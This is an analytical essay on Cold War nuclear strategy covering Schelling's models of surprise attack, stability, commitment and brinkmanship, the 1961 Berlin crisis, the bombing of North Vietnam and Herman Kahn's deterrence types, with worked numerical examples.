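If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both choose to wait, because waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4. If one side's chance rises to 80 per cent, the other chooses to attack, because attacking is worth 0.1 and waiting −0.14. The first side knows this and attacks too. Both sides choose to attack only if that chance rises above 50 per cent.

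Schelling had expected suspicion to build up gradually, but in this model it did not. If the known risk is too small to justify shooting, the burglar and the householder can both see that, and neither has to worry about what the other fears. Rational players who know the basic risks are driven to attack only when those risks are already large enough to justify it.

But it is a lot to assume that both sides know the risks. American intelligence agencies could not count Soviet missiles correctly in 1960, let alone estimate the chance that a Soviet commander would panic.

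Schelling then looked for conditions under which suspicion would build up. One is nervousness, where each man's hand shakes more as he watches the other's shake. Another is a government that decides by vote. Its members may need different amounts of evidence to favour an attack, so a majority for attacking becomes more likely as the danger grows.

Schelling gave most attention to warning systems. A radar operator may mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and without spending more money, a government can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A government that grows more afraid of attack will sensibly demand less evidence before it launches. This makes it more likely to launch by mistake, so the other government has more to fear and demands less evidence too.

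How far the risk rises depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. To illustrate with numbers that are not Schelling's, suppose each side would have a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake if its opponent posed no danger. Suppose it also adds half a percentage point for every point of risk it sees in the other. The two chances then settle at 4 per cent. If each side adds nine-tenths of a point instead, they settle at 20 per cent. If each adds a full point or more, they never settle. Schelling's general condition for settling was that the two sides' rates of reaction, multiplied together, must be less than one. The result is what he called a stable equilibrium, in which a passing scare raises the risk only temporarily.

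Both sides would be safer if both demanded more evidence before attacking, but Schelling saw that such a bargain would be hard to enforce. It would mainly govern what officers do in an emergency, which no inspector can observe in advance, and the first proof of cheating might be a war. He thought it more practical to change things that both sides could see. One side might visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, where one partner should buy the other a padlock if he cannot afford his own.

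### Why more missiles can be safer

After some time at RAND, Schelling tied this problem to the survival of retaliatory forces. In a Western gunfight, whoever shoots first lives, so both men have a reason to draw. If each were sure of surviving long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first. By this reasoning, a missile submarine that nobody can find is reassuring even when the enemy owns it. Schelling thought the US Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines, but that Americans should perhaps hope it would fail.

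The same reasoning led him to conclude that two sides with equal forces may be safer when both forces are larger, which surprised people who equated safety with disarmament. The table gives an example in which each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at, and a side needs 10 surviving missiles to deter an attack.

| Missiles on each side | Missiles needed to cut the other side to 10 | Attacking missiles per target |
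|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 40 | 80 | 2 |
| 80 | 240 | 3 |
| 200 | about 860 | 4.3 |

One shot at each of 20 missiles leaves 10 on average. Forty missiles need two shots each, the first leaving 20 on average and the second 10. For a force of *N* missiles, the attacker needs *N* × log₂(*N*/10) shots. This formula allows fractions of a shot; with whole missiles, the last figure would be 880.

If each side has 20 missiles, either can disarm the other by firing all of them, but if each has 200, the side attacked still has 100 left to retaliate with. Larger forces also make it harder to cheat on an agreement, because a side with 200 missiles would have to build and hide about 660 more to disarm an opponent that also has 200. In Schelling's own example, 100 missiles had to survive an attack. To leave fewer than that, an attacker would need just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, but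 more than 2,400 against a force of 800.

He warned that this calculation was too simplified to be a strong argument for an arms race. It assumes that the attacker fires all its missiles at once, or cannot see which targets it has already hit. The result also depends heavily on accuracy. If each missile had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, roughly 300 would be enough to disarm a force of 200. From the 1970s both countries also put several warheads on one missile, so each could threaten several others, and equal numbers of missiles gave less protection than they do in the table.

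### Where the idea of stability came from

Wilson traces the idea of stability to economics, though historians and strategists have usually assumed that it grew out of Wohlstetter's worry about vulnerable bombers. In the 1940s Schelling built models of the national economy in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes, in which income and spending push each other up or down until they settle. Keynesians called the growth of an initial push the "multiplier", and in 1958 Schelling used the same word for the growth of fear. He also tested for stability in the same way he had on a graph of national income in 1947, by checking whether one curve crossed another from below.

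Wilson then follows the word through Wohlstetter's papers. In November 1957 Wohlstetter was already attacking the belief that the balance of terror was automatic. In May 1958, a month after Schelling's first draft circulated at RAND, he complained in his lecture notes of "optimism on the stability of the balance of terror". In September he began a sentence by calling the balance unstable, crossed the word out, and wrote that the balance was not automatic and that devising a "stable equilibrium" would take ingenuity.

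Schelling learned from Wohlstetter in return. He reached RAND in late summer, and by December he was writing that the balance is stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Brodie, Kaufmann and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, soon described stability in much the same way.

These dates are good evidence for where Wohlstetter found the word, but less so for where he found the idea, since RAND had already argued in its 1956 report that a large unprotected force might invite attack. Wilson acknowledges that Schelling never saw any connection between his economics and his work on deterrence.

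Within a year, stability had two meanings. It could mean that the risk of war falls back after a scare, or that both sides have forces that can survive a first strike. These often go together, but two countries with well-protected missiles might still have commanders who react too quickly to a false alarm.

The word "stability" later took on more meanings. Strategic stability commonly means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build more weapons. In the RAND report *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) defined first-strike stability as the likelihood that nobody launches a large nuclear attack on an opponent's homeland over a long period, such as a century. By that definition, a government can improve stability by avoiding crises as well as by protecting its missiles. Davis complained that people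 called the weapons they liked stabilizing and the ones they disliked destabilizing, "with no concrete sense of what the words mean".

In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) cites the nuclear policy scholar James Acton's finding that supporters of the term "strategic stability" have never agreed on one definition. One reason is that different kinds of stability can conflict. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that if nuclear war becomes very unlikely, governments may feel freer to fight smaller wars. Gavin also describes the SS-20, a Soviet missile aimed at Western Europe in the 1970s. It was mobile and hard to destroy, as American negotiators had said a stabilizing weapon should be, but its deployment set off one of the last great crises of the Cold War.

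A promise to defend an ally such as West Germany with nuclear weapons might require some willingness to use them first, and perfect first-strike stability would make that promise harder to believe. Gavin treats this as a basic contradiction in American policy. Davis thought people had exaggerated it, because the threat to strike even a few Soviet targets depended more on will than on the ability to destroy Soviet missiles.

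### Did the strategists misread 1914 and 1941?

Schelling and his colleagues feared that the design and readiness of weapons could cause a war that nobody wanted. They drew much of this fear from the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and from the crisis of July 1914 that began the First World War. The historian Gavin argues that they misread both events.

In Gavin's account, the attack on Pearl Harbor followed an American demand that Japan renounce its alliance with Germany and Italy, give up its gains in Southeast Asia and leave China. Both governments understood that this made war very likely. Gavin compares it to the United States demanding in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe, while trying to cut off resources the Soviets needed to survive.

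Strategists remembered July 1914 as a crisis in which mobilization timetables pushed governments into war. Gavin replies that most historians now see that war as the result of deliberate political choices. He quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who thought Schelling and others had drawn the wrong lessons about generals and runaway military systems. Trachtenberg wanted people to ask "what should have been done politically", both during the crisis and before it.

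Gavin adds that arms races need not end in war. Britain and France were in the most intense naval race of the mid-nineteenth century but did not fight each other. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union reached an understanding over Germany and Berlin in 1963, when American nuclear forces were far superior, and that their relations worsened in the 1970s after treaties had codified a stable balance.

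The historical criticism is sound but limited, and it weakens some of the strategists' claims more than others. RAND had used Pearl Harbor to show that a government may expect war and still not know where or when the attack will come. Gavin accepts that the United States was surprised in this sense, since it thought an attack on the Philippines far more likely. In 1914, political leaders did choose war, but Germany's only war plan sent its army west through Belgium once Russia mobilized. That plan helps explain how a quarrel over Serbia spread to Belgium within days.

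Nor does it follow that weapons matter little because wars begin in politics. In the simple model, a political crisis lowers the value of peace. Suppose a government faces humiliation or revolt, and continued peace is now worth 0.75 to it instead of 1. Ellsberg's formula gives these critical risks:

| Value of striking first | Critical risk in normal times | Critical risk in a political crisis |
|---|---|---|
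| 0.2 (protected forces) | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 (exposed forces) | 0.30 | 0.07 |

If the other side's forces are well protected, the crisis barely changes the decision. If they are exposed, believing there is a 7 per cent chance of attack is enough to make striking look better than waiting. Wohlstetter had made much the same point without numbers when he called deterrence a matter of comparative risks. The model cannot explain how such a crisis arises or how diplomats might end it, so Gavin's emphasis on politics is a useful correction.

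Schelling's view in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) was also closer to Gavin's than the phrase "accidental war" suggests. He wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident is dangerous when it forces leaders to decide quickly, as they must if their forces might not survive the next hour. He thought that keeping armed bombers in the air might cause more accidents but still make war less likely, because a president whose bombers were safely airborne could wait for better evidence. The other side, knowing that he could wait, would have less reason to hurry too.

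Ending a scare could also be dangerous. If both countries go on full alert, each is hard to surprise, but the first to stand down is exposed to the other. Crews on full alert are also more likely to have accidents and read too much into them. Schelling wanted the two governments to plan in advance how they would stand down together.

Both sides had false alarms. On 28 October 1962, in the last hours of the Cuban missile crisis, American radar operators reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because a test tape was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. In November 1979 warning computers in Colorado displayed a massive Soviet attack after a training program got into the live system, and in June 1980 a faulty chip produced more false reports of missiles. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American launches because it registered sunlight on clouds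 as rocket flames. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

An accident could also have looked like an attack. The bomber that crashed in Greenland in 1968 had been monitoring the early-warning radar at Thule. If one of its hydrogen bombs had exploded there, the radar would have gone silent, as it would have in a Soviet attack.

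None of these alarms led to war. This fits Gavin's view that leaders do not start wars because of a radar warning, but it also fits Schelling's view that people whose forces would probably survive an attack can wait. There are too few cases to distinguish between the two explanations, or between a risk of one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. The wars in Gavin's historical record are also a limited guide, because before the missile age no government had to decide within half an hour whether its country was about to be destroyed.

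Davis argued that even a small risk of nuclear war was worth trying to reduce, because the war would be so destructive. He gave less weight than most strategists to calculations of how many missiles would survive. He thought the most dangerous beliefs in a crisis would be that total war had become inevitable and that the enemy was almost certain to strike first. Leaders could come to believe either for political reasons, even if every radar was working properly.

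Schelling did not want the fear of war to disappear entirely. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he advised President Kennedy on how to use that fear against the Soviet Union, and Gavin finds little stabilizing in that advice.

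## How can a threat that would destroy both sides be believed?

The American promise to defend West Berlin was the hardest to believe. American, British and French troops held the western half of the city, which lay about a hundred miles inside East Germany and was surrounded by far larger Soviet and East German forces. In November 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, gave the troops six months to leave. He let that deadline pass and set another in June 1961. Some 11,000 Western soldiers could not have held the city for long, so its defense depended on the threat of a wider war, which would probably become nuclear and might destroy American cities.

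Allies doubted the American threat and asked whether the United States would trade Pittsburgh for Paris, as Gavin recalls in Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling noted that nobody doubts that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. He thought the problem of being believed began roughly at a country's border.

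One way to make the promise more believable was to argue that more than a city was at stake. In *Report by Dean Acheson*, the former Secretary of State advised President Kennedy in June 1961 that Berlin had become "an issue of resolution" between the two powers, and that the outcome would largely decide how far Europe and the rest of the world trusted the United States. This gave Kennedy a reason to care more about Berlin, but he presumably still cared more about his country's cities than its reputation, and Khrushchev knew that.

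### Giving up the choice

Schelling's first answer came from ordinary bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so the buyer gains nothing by claiming that $16,000 is his limit. But suppose the buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale, the buyer gets the house for that amount.

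Schelling called this tactic commitment. A negotiator gains power over an opponent by giving up some of his own freedom to choose and making sure the opponent knows it. The tactic can fail if the seller pays the third person to cancel the bet, or if both sides commit themselves at the same time. If the buyer's letter binding him to pay at most $16,000 crosses in the mail with the seller's letter binding him to accept at least $19,000, they lose a sale that both wanted. In a nuclear crisis, two such commitments could lead to war.

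Soldiers have long used the same tactic, burning bridges behind them to show the enemy that they could not retreat. Schelling's modern example was Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast held by Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government on Taiwan. Chiang moved many of his best troops there. They could hardly have left under fire, so an attack would have forced them to fight and would probably have forced the United States to help them. American troops in Europe served a similar purpose. People called them a "trip wire" because a Soviet attack would kill Americans and make it very hard for Washington to stay out.

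In each case, the opponent has to make the last decision that could avoid a clash. Schelling called this the "last clear chance", a term from accident law. He pointed out that it conflicted with the Pentagon's growing wish for as many options as possible. A president with many options can choose a sensible response, but an enemy may hope that he will choose to do nothing.

A reputation for being irrational can also make a threat believable. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, the police leave an anarchist alone because he carries explosives and they believe he would blow himself up with them. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". Kennedy made a similar threat on 22 October 1962, when he promised a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union if any nuclear missile was launched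 from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere. This contradicted his policy of proportionate response, which his Secretary of Defense had extended that summer to sparing enemy cities at the start of a nuclear war. Schelling thought the threat was still partly believable, because announcing it must have made such a response somewhat more likely. But he doubted that a government that has to look responsible could rely on displays of irrationality for long.

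None of these methods fully solves the problem of Berlin. Even if the Soviets had overrun the garrison, a president would have had to decide whether to start a nuclear war, and the Soviets might have expected him to look for a reason not to. Schelling compared this to what his children called "one more chance".

### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's more original answer was that a government can threaten to do something that might lead to nuclear war, rather than threaten to start one on purpose. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that says it will choose whether to retaliate only reminds the enemy that it would prefer not to. The threat works better if the government cannot be sure of its own response either.

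The chance comes from the same sources as the fears in Schelling's work on surprise attack, such as false alarms and misunderstood orders. He added that even calm governments do not fully control their decisions. Their actions in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room or whether a particular study is finished. Once Soviet and American troops are shooting at each other, neither government can promise that the fighting will stay small.

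Schelling therefore saw Western troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off a general war. The usual reasoning was that the troops were useful if they could stop a Soviet attack, or if their deaths were certain to trigger nuclear retaliation. In Schelling's view, even a small force could deter the Soviets, and so could a limited war that the West expected to lose. He thought the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 had succeeded because it was risky.

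A worked example, with numbers that are not Schelling's, shows why a small risk is easier to believe than a certain war. Suppose a government values keeping West Berlin at 10 and a nuclear war at −1,000, and counts giving up the city as 0. A threat to start a war for certain is a threat to lose 1,000 over something worth 10, and no sensible opponent will believe it. Now suppose the government can take a step that carries a probability *p* of war and otherwise makes the opponent give way. This step is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*, which is above zero as long as *p* is less than 10/1,010, or just under 1 per cent. In general:

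greatest acceptable risk = value of the prize ÷ (value of the prize + cost of war)

| Value of the prize | Cost of war | Greatest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.1% |

Suppose the governments in the first two rows face each other, and every week of crisis brings a 0.25 per cent chance of war. The first government reaches its limit in about four weeks and the second in about nineteen. War would be equally bad for both, but the second holds out longer because it cares more about the prize. If both knew these numbers, the first would give way immediately. In a real crisis, neither knows how much the other cares, and both have reason to exaggerate.

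They may also go past their own limits. After three weeks without a war, the risk from those weeks has passed and the prize is still available. The first government's expected loss from one more week is about 2.5, so it will want to stay whenever it thinks the chance that the opponent will give way that week is above one in four. It can repeat this reasoning every week. Schelling warned against taking comfort from having survived so far, because surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the next one safer.

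Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of this kind of risk. Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery on the way down, with the two opponents roped together, rather than the cliff edge people usually picture, where a leader can decide whether to jump. Neither opponent would jump, but either might slip and pull the other down. The attraction of threatening, say, a one-in-twenty chance of war is that if the opponent ignores the threat, carrying it out still leaves nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding war.

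In practice, nobody can set the odds this precisely. Schelling admitted that a government cannot just announce that it was 2 per cent ready for war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to send more troops, use new weapons or break some limit that both sides had respected, and then guess how much the danger has grown. With the values in the first row of the table, a step that the government thinks carries a 0.5 per cent risk is worth taking, but if the true risk is 5 per cent, the expected loss is about five times the value of the prize. No government has been through enough nuclear crises to learn to tell these two risks apart.

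### Making an opponent act

A threat can be meant to deter an opponent, but it can also be meant to make him do something or stop what he is already doing. Schelling called such threats "compellent" in 1960 and later gave this use of force its usual name, compellence.

In his example of two cars, I can deter you by parking across the road and sitting still, because you then have to decide whether to hit me. If you are parked across the road and I want you to move, I have to drive at you in such a way that only your moving can prevent a crash. Deterrence requires no punishment as long as the opponent behaves, but compellence often requires starting the punishment first and continuing until he complies.

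A very large threat may work worse than a small one because it is harder to believe. If I say "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", you won't row. If I rock the boat, with a small chance of tipping it over, you may decide that rowing is easier. Schelling suggested creating a 1 per cent risk of disaster each week until the opponent complies. The total risk after ten weeks would be nearly 10 per cent, so this only makes sense if the opponent can comply quickly.

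Compellence is also harder for the opponent to accept. A deterred government can say it never meant to attack, but one that withdraws under threat has visibly given way. A government facing a compellent threat also needs to know exactly what would satisfy the other side, and to believe that the punishment will stop once it complies.

In Berlin, either side could end up having to compel the other. While the roads were open, the West only had to stay where it was. If the Soviets closed them, the West would have to send an armed column to reopen them. In 1948 the Western powers had avoided this by supplying the city by air, so Soviet pilots would have had to shoot first to stop the flights.

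### The memo of July 1961

By the summer of 1961, American planners were considering what to do if the Soviets closed the roads to West Berlin, the United States sent a division up the motorway, and Soviet and East German forces destroyed it. Schelling answered in a paper dated 5 July, "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis". Kennedy had it with him in Hyannis Port on the weekend of 21 July, while he prepared a televised speech on the crisis.

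As Gavin summarises the paper, Schelling thought a threat of immediate all-out nuclear attack would not be believed. He also saw little point in using nuclear weapons to win a battle in Germany, because the fighting would either pause or turn into general war. He thought that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". The number of targets destroyed would matter much less than what Soviet leaders concluded about the risk of continuing.

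Gavin takes this to mean that the United States had to be ready to explode a weapon on Soviet territory to show its resolve. He assumes Schelling was writing about a case where the West was already losing a conventional battle, though Schelling did not say so in the paper. Schelling thought the Soviets might respond with a few selective strikes of their own.

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote on the document that it had made a "deep impression" on the president. His note is good evidence that Kennedy paid attention to it, but not that he agreed with it. Gavin suspects that Kennedy was appalled.

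Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, thought the idea would fail and called it "a mug's game". If the Americans used three weapons, he said, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve. Somebody would eventually decide "to use the advantages for a first strike". If each side kept doubling, the eighth strike would take 384 weapons. Herman Kahn would soon arrange such steps into an escalation ladder, but Nitze did not expect anyone to escalate one step at a time.

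Gavin takes these words from a 1983 interview with Nitze, but Nitze had made much the same argument during the crisis. According to the minutes of a White House meeting on 10 October 1961, he warned that small nuclear strikes would tempt the Soviets to launch a large one. He concluded that the United States should seriously consider making the first large strike itself. McNamara replied that neither side could be sure of winning that way.

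Nitze had found a real weakness in the demonstration strike. In Ellsberg's terms, such a strike makes each side think the other more likely to attack, which is most dangerous when forces are vulnerable to attack. In 1961 the Soviet Union's few intercontinental missiles stood on open launch pads, so Soviet leaders who saw a nuclear explosion on their territory would have had to decide quickly whether it was a message or the start of an attack on those missiles.

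Officials continued to consider the idea, however. That October the CIA's *Probable Soviet and Other Reactions to Certain US Military Measures* (1961) covered reactions to "selective use" of nuclear weapons over Berlin. On 23 October Kennedy approved a plan for the crisis, National Security Action Memorandum 109. One of its options, if conventional fighting failed, was a selective nuclear attack meant mainly to show that the Allies were willing to use such weapons. This option is close to Schelling's advice, but other officials had been thinking along the same lines, so it may not have come from him.

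In September 1961 Schelling ran war games about Berlin for some of the officials who would have handled the real crisis. Kaplan, the historian of RAND, recounts that the players on both sides kept looking for ways to avoid fighting, and that the organisers had trouble getting a war started. This suggests that leaders may be more cautious than theories of brinkmanship assume, although no lives were at stake in the games.

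The real crisis ended without a test of the memo. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall on 13 August. Khrushchev had already dropped his deadline when American and Soviet tanks faced each other in late October at Checkpoint Charlie, a Berlin crossing point. The standoff lasted about sixteen hours, until private messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev helped to arrange a withdrawal.

### The bombing of North Vietnam

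The United States tried compellence for longer, and with more bloodshed, against North Vietnam. In 1964 the government in Hanoi was sending men and supplies to the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense and an old friend of Schelling's, helped plan a bombing campaign to put gradually increasing pressure on Hanoi until it stopped sending them. President Johnson began the campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, on 2 March 1965.

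The bombing was meant to send Hanoi a message. A description of *Arms and Influence* reproduced by the Rising Powers Initiative, a Washington research programme, summarises Schelling's view that it was "aimed at decisions as much as bridges". American aircraft began with targets in the south of North Vietnam and gradually moved north. At first they left most of Hanoi and the port of Haiphong alone so that the North Vietnamese would still have much to lose. Johnson also paused the bombing at times to see whether Hanoi would respond, including for thirty-seven days from Christmas 1965.

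Hanoi did not do what the Americans wanted. It sent more soldiers south each year, and it got new supplies and air defences from China and the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1966, a group of scientists known as Jason studied the bombing for the Pentagon and concluded that it had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. By the time Johnson ended the campaign on 1 November 1968, American aircraft had dropped more than 600,000 tons of bombs on the North.

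Schelling's own theory helps to explain the failure. In the worked example, the side that values the prize more can wait longer, and the prize was clearly worth more to Hanoi. Hanoi was fighting to unite its country, while McNaughton wrote in March 1965 that 70 per cent of the American aim was to avoid a humiliating defeat that would damage America's reputation as a guarantor. The demand that Hanoi stop sending men through the jungle was also poorly suited to compellence, because the Americans could not easily see whether Hanoi had complied, and Hanoi could start again as soon as the bombing ended.

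People disagree about how responsible Schelling was for this. Gavin writes that the Johnson administration put into practice Schelling's belief that measured bombing could change Hanoi's behaviour, through the plans of his "protégé" McNaughton. Kaplan gives a more complicated account of a 1964 meeting at which McNaughton asked Schelling what the United States should demand and how bombing could achieve it. They could not think of anything Hanoi would agree to stop doing that the Americans could verify and Hanoi could not simply resume later. Schelling reportedly advised that any bombing should last no more than about three weeks, because if it had not worked by then, it never would. If so, Johnson went against his advice by continuing the bombing for more than three years.

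Johnson had other reasons to increase the bombing slowly. He feared that a sudden, heavy attack would bring China into the war, as the American advance had in Korea in 1950. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a much heavier campaign from the start, while some of his civilian advisers wanted no bombing at all. Gradual pressure was an obvious compromise, and he might well have chosen it without any theory.

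Schelling seems to have made the plan sound more reasonable than it was without causing it. His doubts also had limits. In 1966, with the bombing in its second year, he wrote in *Arms and Influence* that a similar campaign against China would surely lead people to consider nuclear weapons. Military Strategy Magazine makes the broader criticism that Schelling's ideas about bargaining and coercion are the kind of fixed model that Clausewitz warned commanders not to rely on.

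Many officers disliked the approach for another reason. Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, explains that American officers expect to keep the initiative at all times and associate the word "coercion" with blackmail. Few of them think of killing and dying as just a form of communication. Some later blamed the defeat on the slow increase in bombing, though it is not clear that a faster campaign would have achieved more, because North Vietnam had little industry to destroy and received most of its weapons from abroad.

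### Reassurance and fear

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and his co-author Morton Halperin wanted the two powers to make accidental and unwanted war less likely. During the same period, in *The Strategy of Conflict* and *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explained how a government could use the fear of such a war to its advantage. Gavin considers this a contradiction. Robert Jervis, a political scientist sympathetic to Schelling, observed in 1993 that when Schelling wrote on arms control, he wanted each state to show that it would not attack if the other did not, but when he wrote on deterrence, he wanted each state to show that it would not back down. Trachtenberg found the same tension in all the leading strategists of the time.

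The best defence of Schelling is that the United States had allies to protect. If it had only wanted to prevent an attack on its own cities, a force that could survive a first strike might have been enough. But it had also promised to defend Western Europe against larger armies, and it hoped this promise would keep countries such as West Germany from building their own bombs. Gavin himself says these aims best explain why American policy mixed threats with reassurance. A purely reassuring policy might have led the allies to provide for their own defence.

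The two ideas are also more compatible than they first appear. Schelling pointed out in 1960 that every deterrent threat contains a promise not to attack if the other side behaves. An opponent who expects an attack anyway has no reason to hold back. Protected forces also help keep small risks from growing, because they give both sides time to think after a clash on the road to Berlin.

This defence works better for some of Schelling's advice than for the rest. Keeping a garrison in Berlin creates a risk only if the other side attacks, and both sides can see the garrison and get used to it. Exploding a nuclear weapon over the Soviet Union would deliberately create a new danger when both sides were most frightened. Arms control probably could not have made that safe.

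Gavin also doubts that real leaders want to play this game. He told Texas National Security Review that Richard Nixon was the only president he could find who was really willing to take such risks, and that even Nixon backed off. In October 1973 the United States put its nuclear forces on alert during a war in the Middle East, partly as a signal to Moscow. According to Gavin, Soviet records show that Soviet leaders did not really understand the signal. A signal that the other side does not understand adds to the danger without changing that side's behaviour.

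### Resolve and the nuclear balance

The table of acceptable risks suggests two ways to win a crisis. A government can care more about the prize, or it can expect to lose less in a war. If better weapons or defences cut its expected loss in a war from 1,000 to 500, the risk it will accept roughly doubles. Matthew Kroenig made this argument in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). Across fifty-two pairings of nuclear states in crises, he found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to get what it wanted, and that the political stakes mattered too.

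Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion the same year in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*. They studied more than 200 threats from 1918 to 2001 that were meant to force another country to change its behaviour. Countries with nuclear weapons did not succeed more often than countries without them. Their explanation was that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory, and that using them to punish a country would also have severe consequences for the attacker.

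The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because Kroenig compared nuclear states with one another across crises of every kind, while Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at compellence and included many countries that had no bomb. Neither study has a fair sample, because governments choose which crises to enter. A weaker state that challenges a stronger one, for example, probably cares a great deal about the issue. I put more weight on the finding about compellence, which rests on more cases and fits what happened in Vietnam.

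The Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it is to tell why one side backs down. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, Brodie saw Moscow "backing down in haste when resolutely confronted", which would support the view that resolve decides a crisis. But the United States also had many more nuclear weapons, far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and arguably more at stake so close to its own coast. The result was also partly a bargain, since Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

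In *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), George and Smoke studied cases including the Berlin deadline crisis of 1958–59 and found that challengers often looked for forms of pressure they thought they could control and reverse. Khrushchev's deadlines fit this pattern because he could postpone them whenever he liked. A threat of nuclear war may stop an invasion without stopping lesser forms of pressure like these.

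Researchers disagree about Acheson's claim that backing down over Berlin would ruin confidence in the United States. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how American and British officials judged Khrushchev's threats between 1958 and 1961. Khrushchev kept setting deadlines and letting them pass, yet Western officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet power grew. Press concluded that leaders judge a threat by the other side's present strength and interests, and pay little attention to whether it has bluffed before. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagreed in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), after finding that countries that had backed down were more likely to be challenged later. If Press is right, the United States could have given way on something as small as Quemoy without endangering Berlin, and much of the risk it ran to protect its reputation was unnecessary.

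## What did Herman Kahn add, and why was he so controversial?

Schelling tried to make a ruinous threat believable by leaving part of it to chance, while Herman Kahn tried to make it believable by reducing the damage a war would do. Kahn wanted fallout shelters and evacuation plans because a government that expects to lose less in a war can accept a greater risk of one.

He made the case in twelve hours of lectures at Princeton in 1959 and published them the next year as *On Thermonuclear War*. The book sold 30,000 copies, according to *Herman Kahn* (2010), John Wohlstetter's annotated collection of extracts from Kahn's works. Most of Kahn's readers had never seen anyone calculate the aftermath of a nuclear war.

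### Three kinds of deterrence

In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960), Kahn sorted deterrence by what it prevents. Type I deters a direct attack on the United States. Type II uses strategic threats to deter extreme provocations short of that, such as an invasion of Western Europe. Type III deters smaller provocations by making them unprofitable through limited responses, military or otherwise.

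Kahn used these types to argue that second-strike capability was not enough. It provides Type I deterrence, but Type II relies on a threat to strike the Soviet Union first if it attacks another country. Carrying out that threat would expose the United States to retaliation from the surviving Soviet forces. If American cities are vulnerable to that retaliation, Soviet leaders may doubt the threat, however many American missiles are safe in silos.

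Kahn used Berlin as his test case. In an article extract printed in 1960, he imagined a new crisis there in which the United States had excellent Type I deterrence and little else. American negotiators would hint at something very violent but be afraid to spell it out, "for nothing that they could spell out would be credible". He compared this position to a non-aggression treaty with the Soviet Union, with almost 200 million Americans as hostages. To escape it, he thought the country needed an "alternative to peace", meaning the ability to fight a war, survive it and recover.

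Kahn also pointed to the threat of rearmament, which did not require using nuclear weapons. If the Soviets took West Berlin and humiliated the United States, Americans would probably double their military budget to about $100 billion a year and tighten the NATO alliance, much as they had rearmed after the attack on South Korea in 1950. The Soviets would gain the city but face a far stronger opponent. This threat was easier to believe than a nuclear one, because the United States had rearmed before and could do so again without risking its cities.

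Kahn saw a drawback in Type II deterrence but did not remove it. A country with shelters, evacuation plans and accurate missiles can more easily strike first, so its opponent has more reason to fear that it will. Kahn warned against driving Soviet leaders to conclude "better a fearful end than an endless fear", and he wanted to make them no more insecure than necessary. But the promise to Europe depended on Soviet leaders believing that the United States might attack first, and strengthening that belief would lower the Soviet critical risk.

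### Deaths and years of recovery

Kahn's best-known table, "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States", matched American deaths with the time the economy might need to recover.

| Americans killed | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people, so roughly one in nine would survive in the last row. Kahn thought that people who called nuclear war the end of everything were treating all seven rows as the same. If preparation could cut deaths from 40 million to 10 million, it would save 30 million lives and fifteen years of rebuilding.

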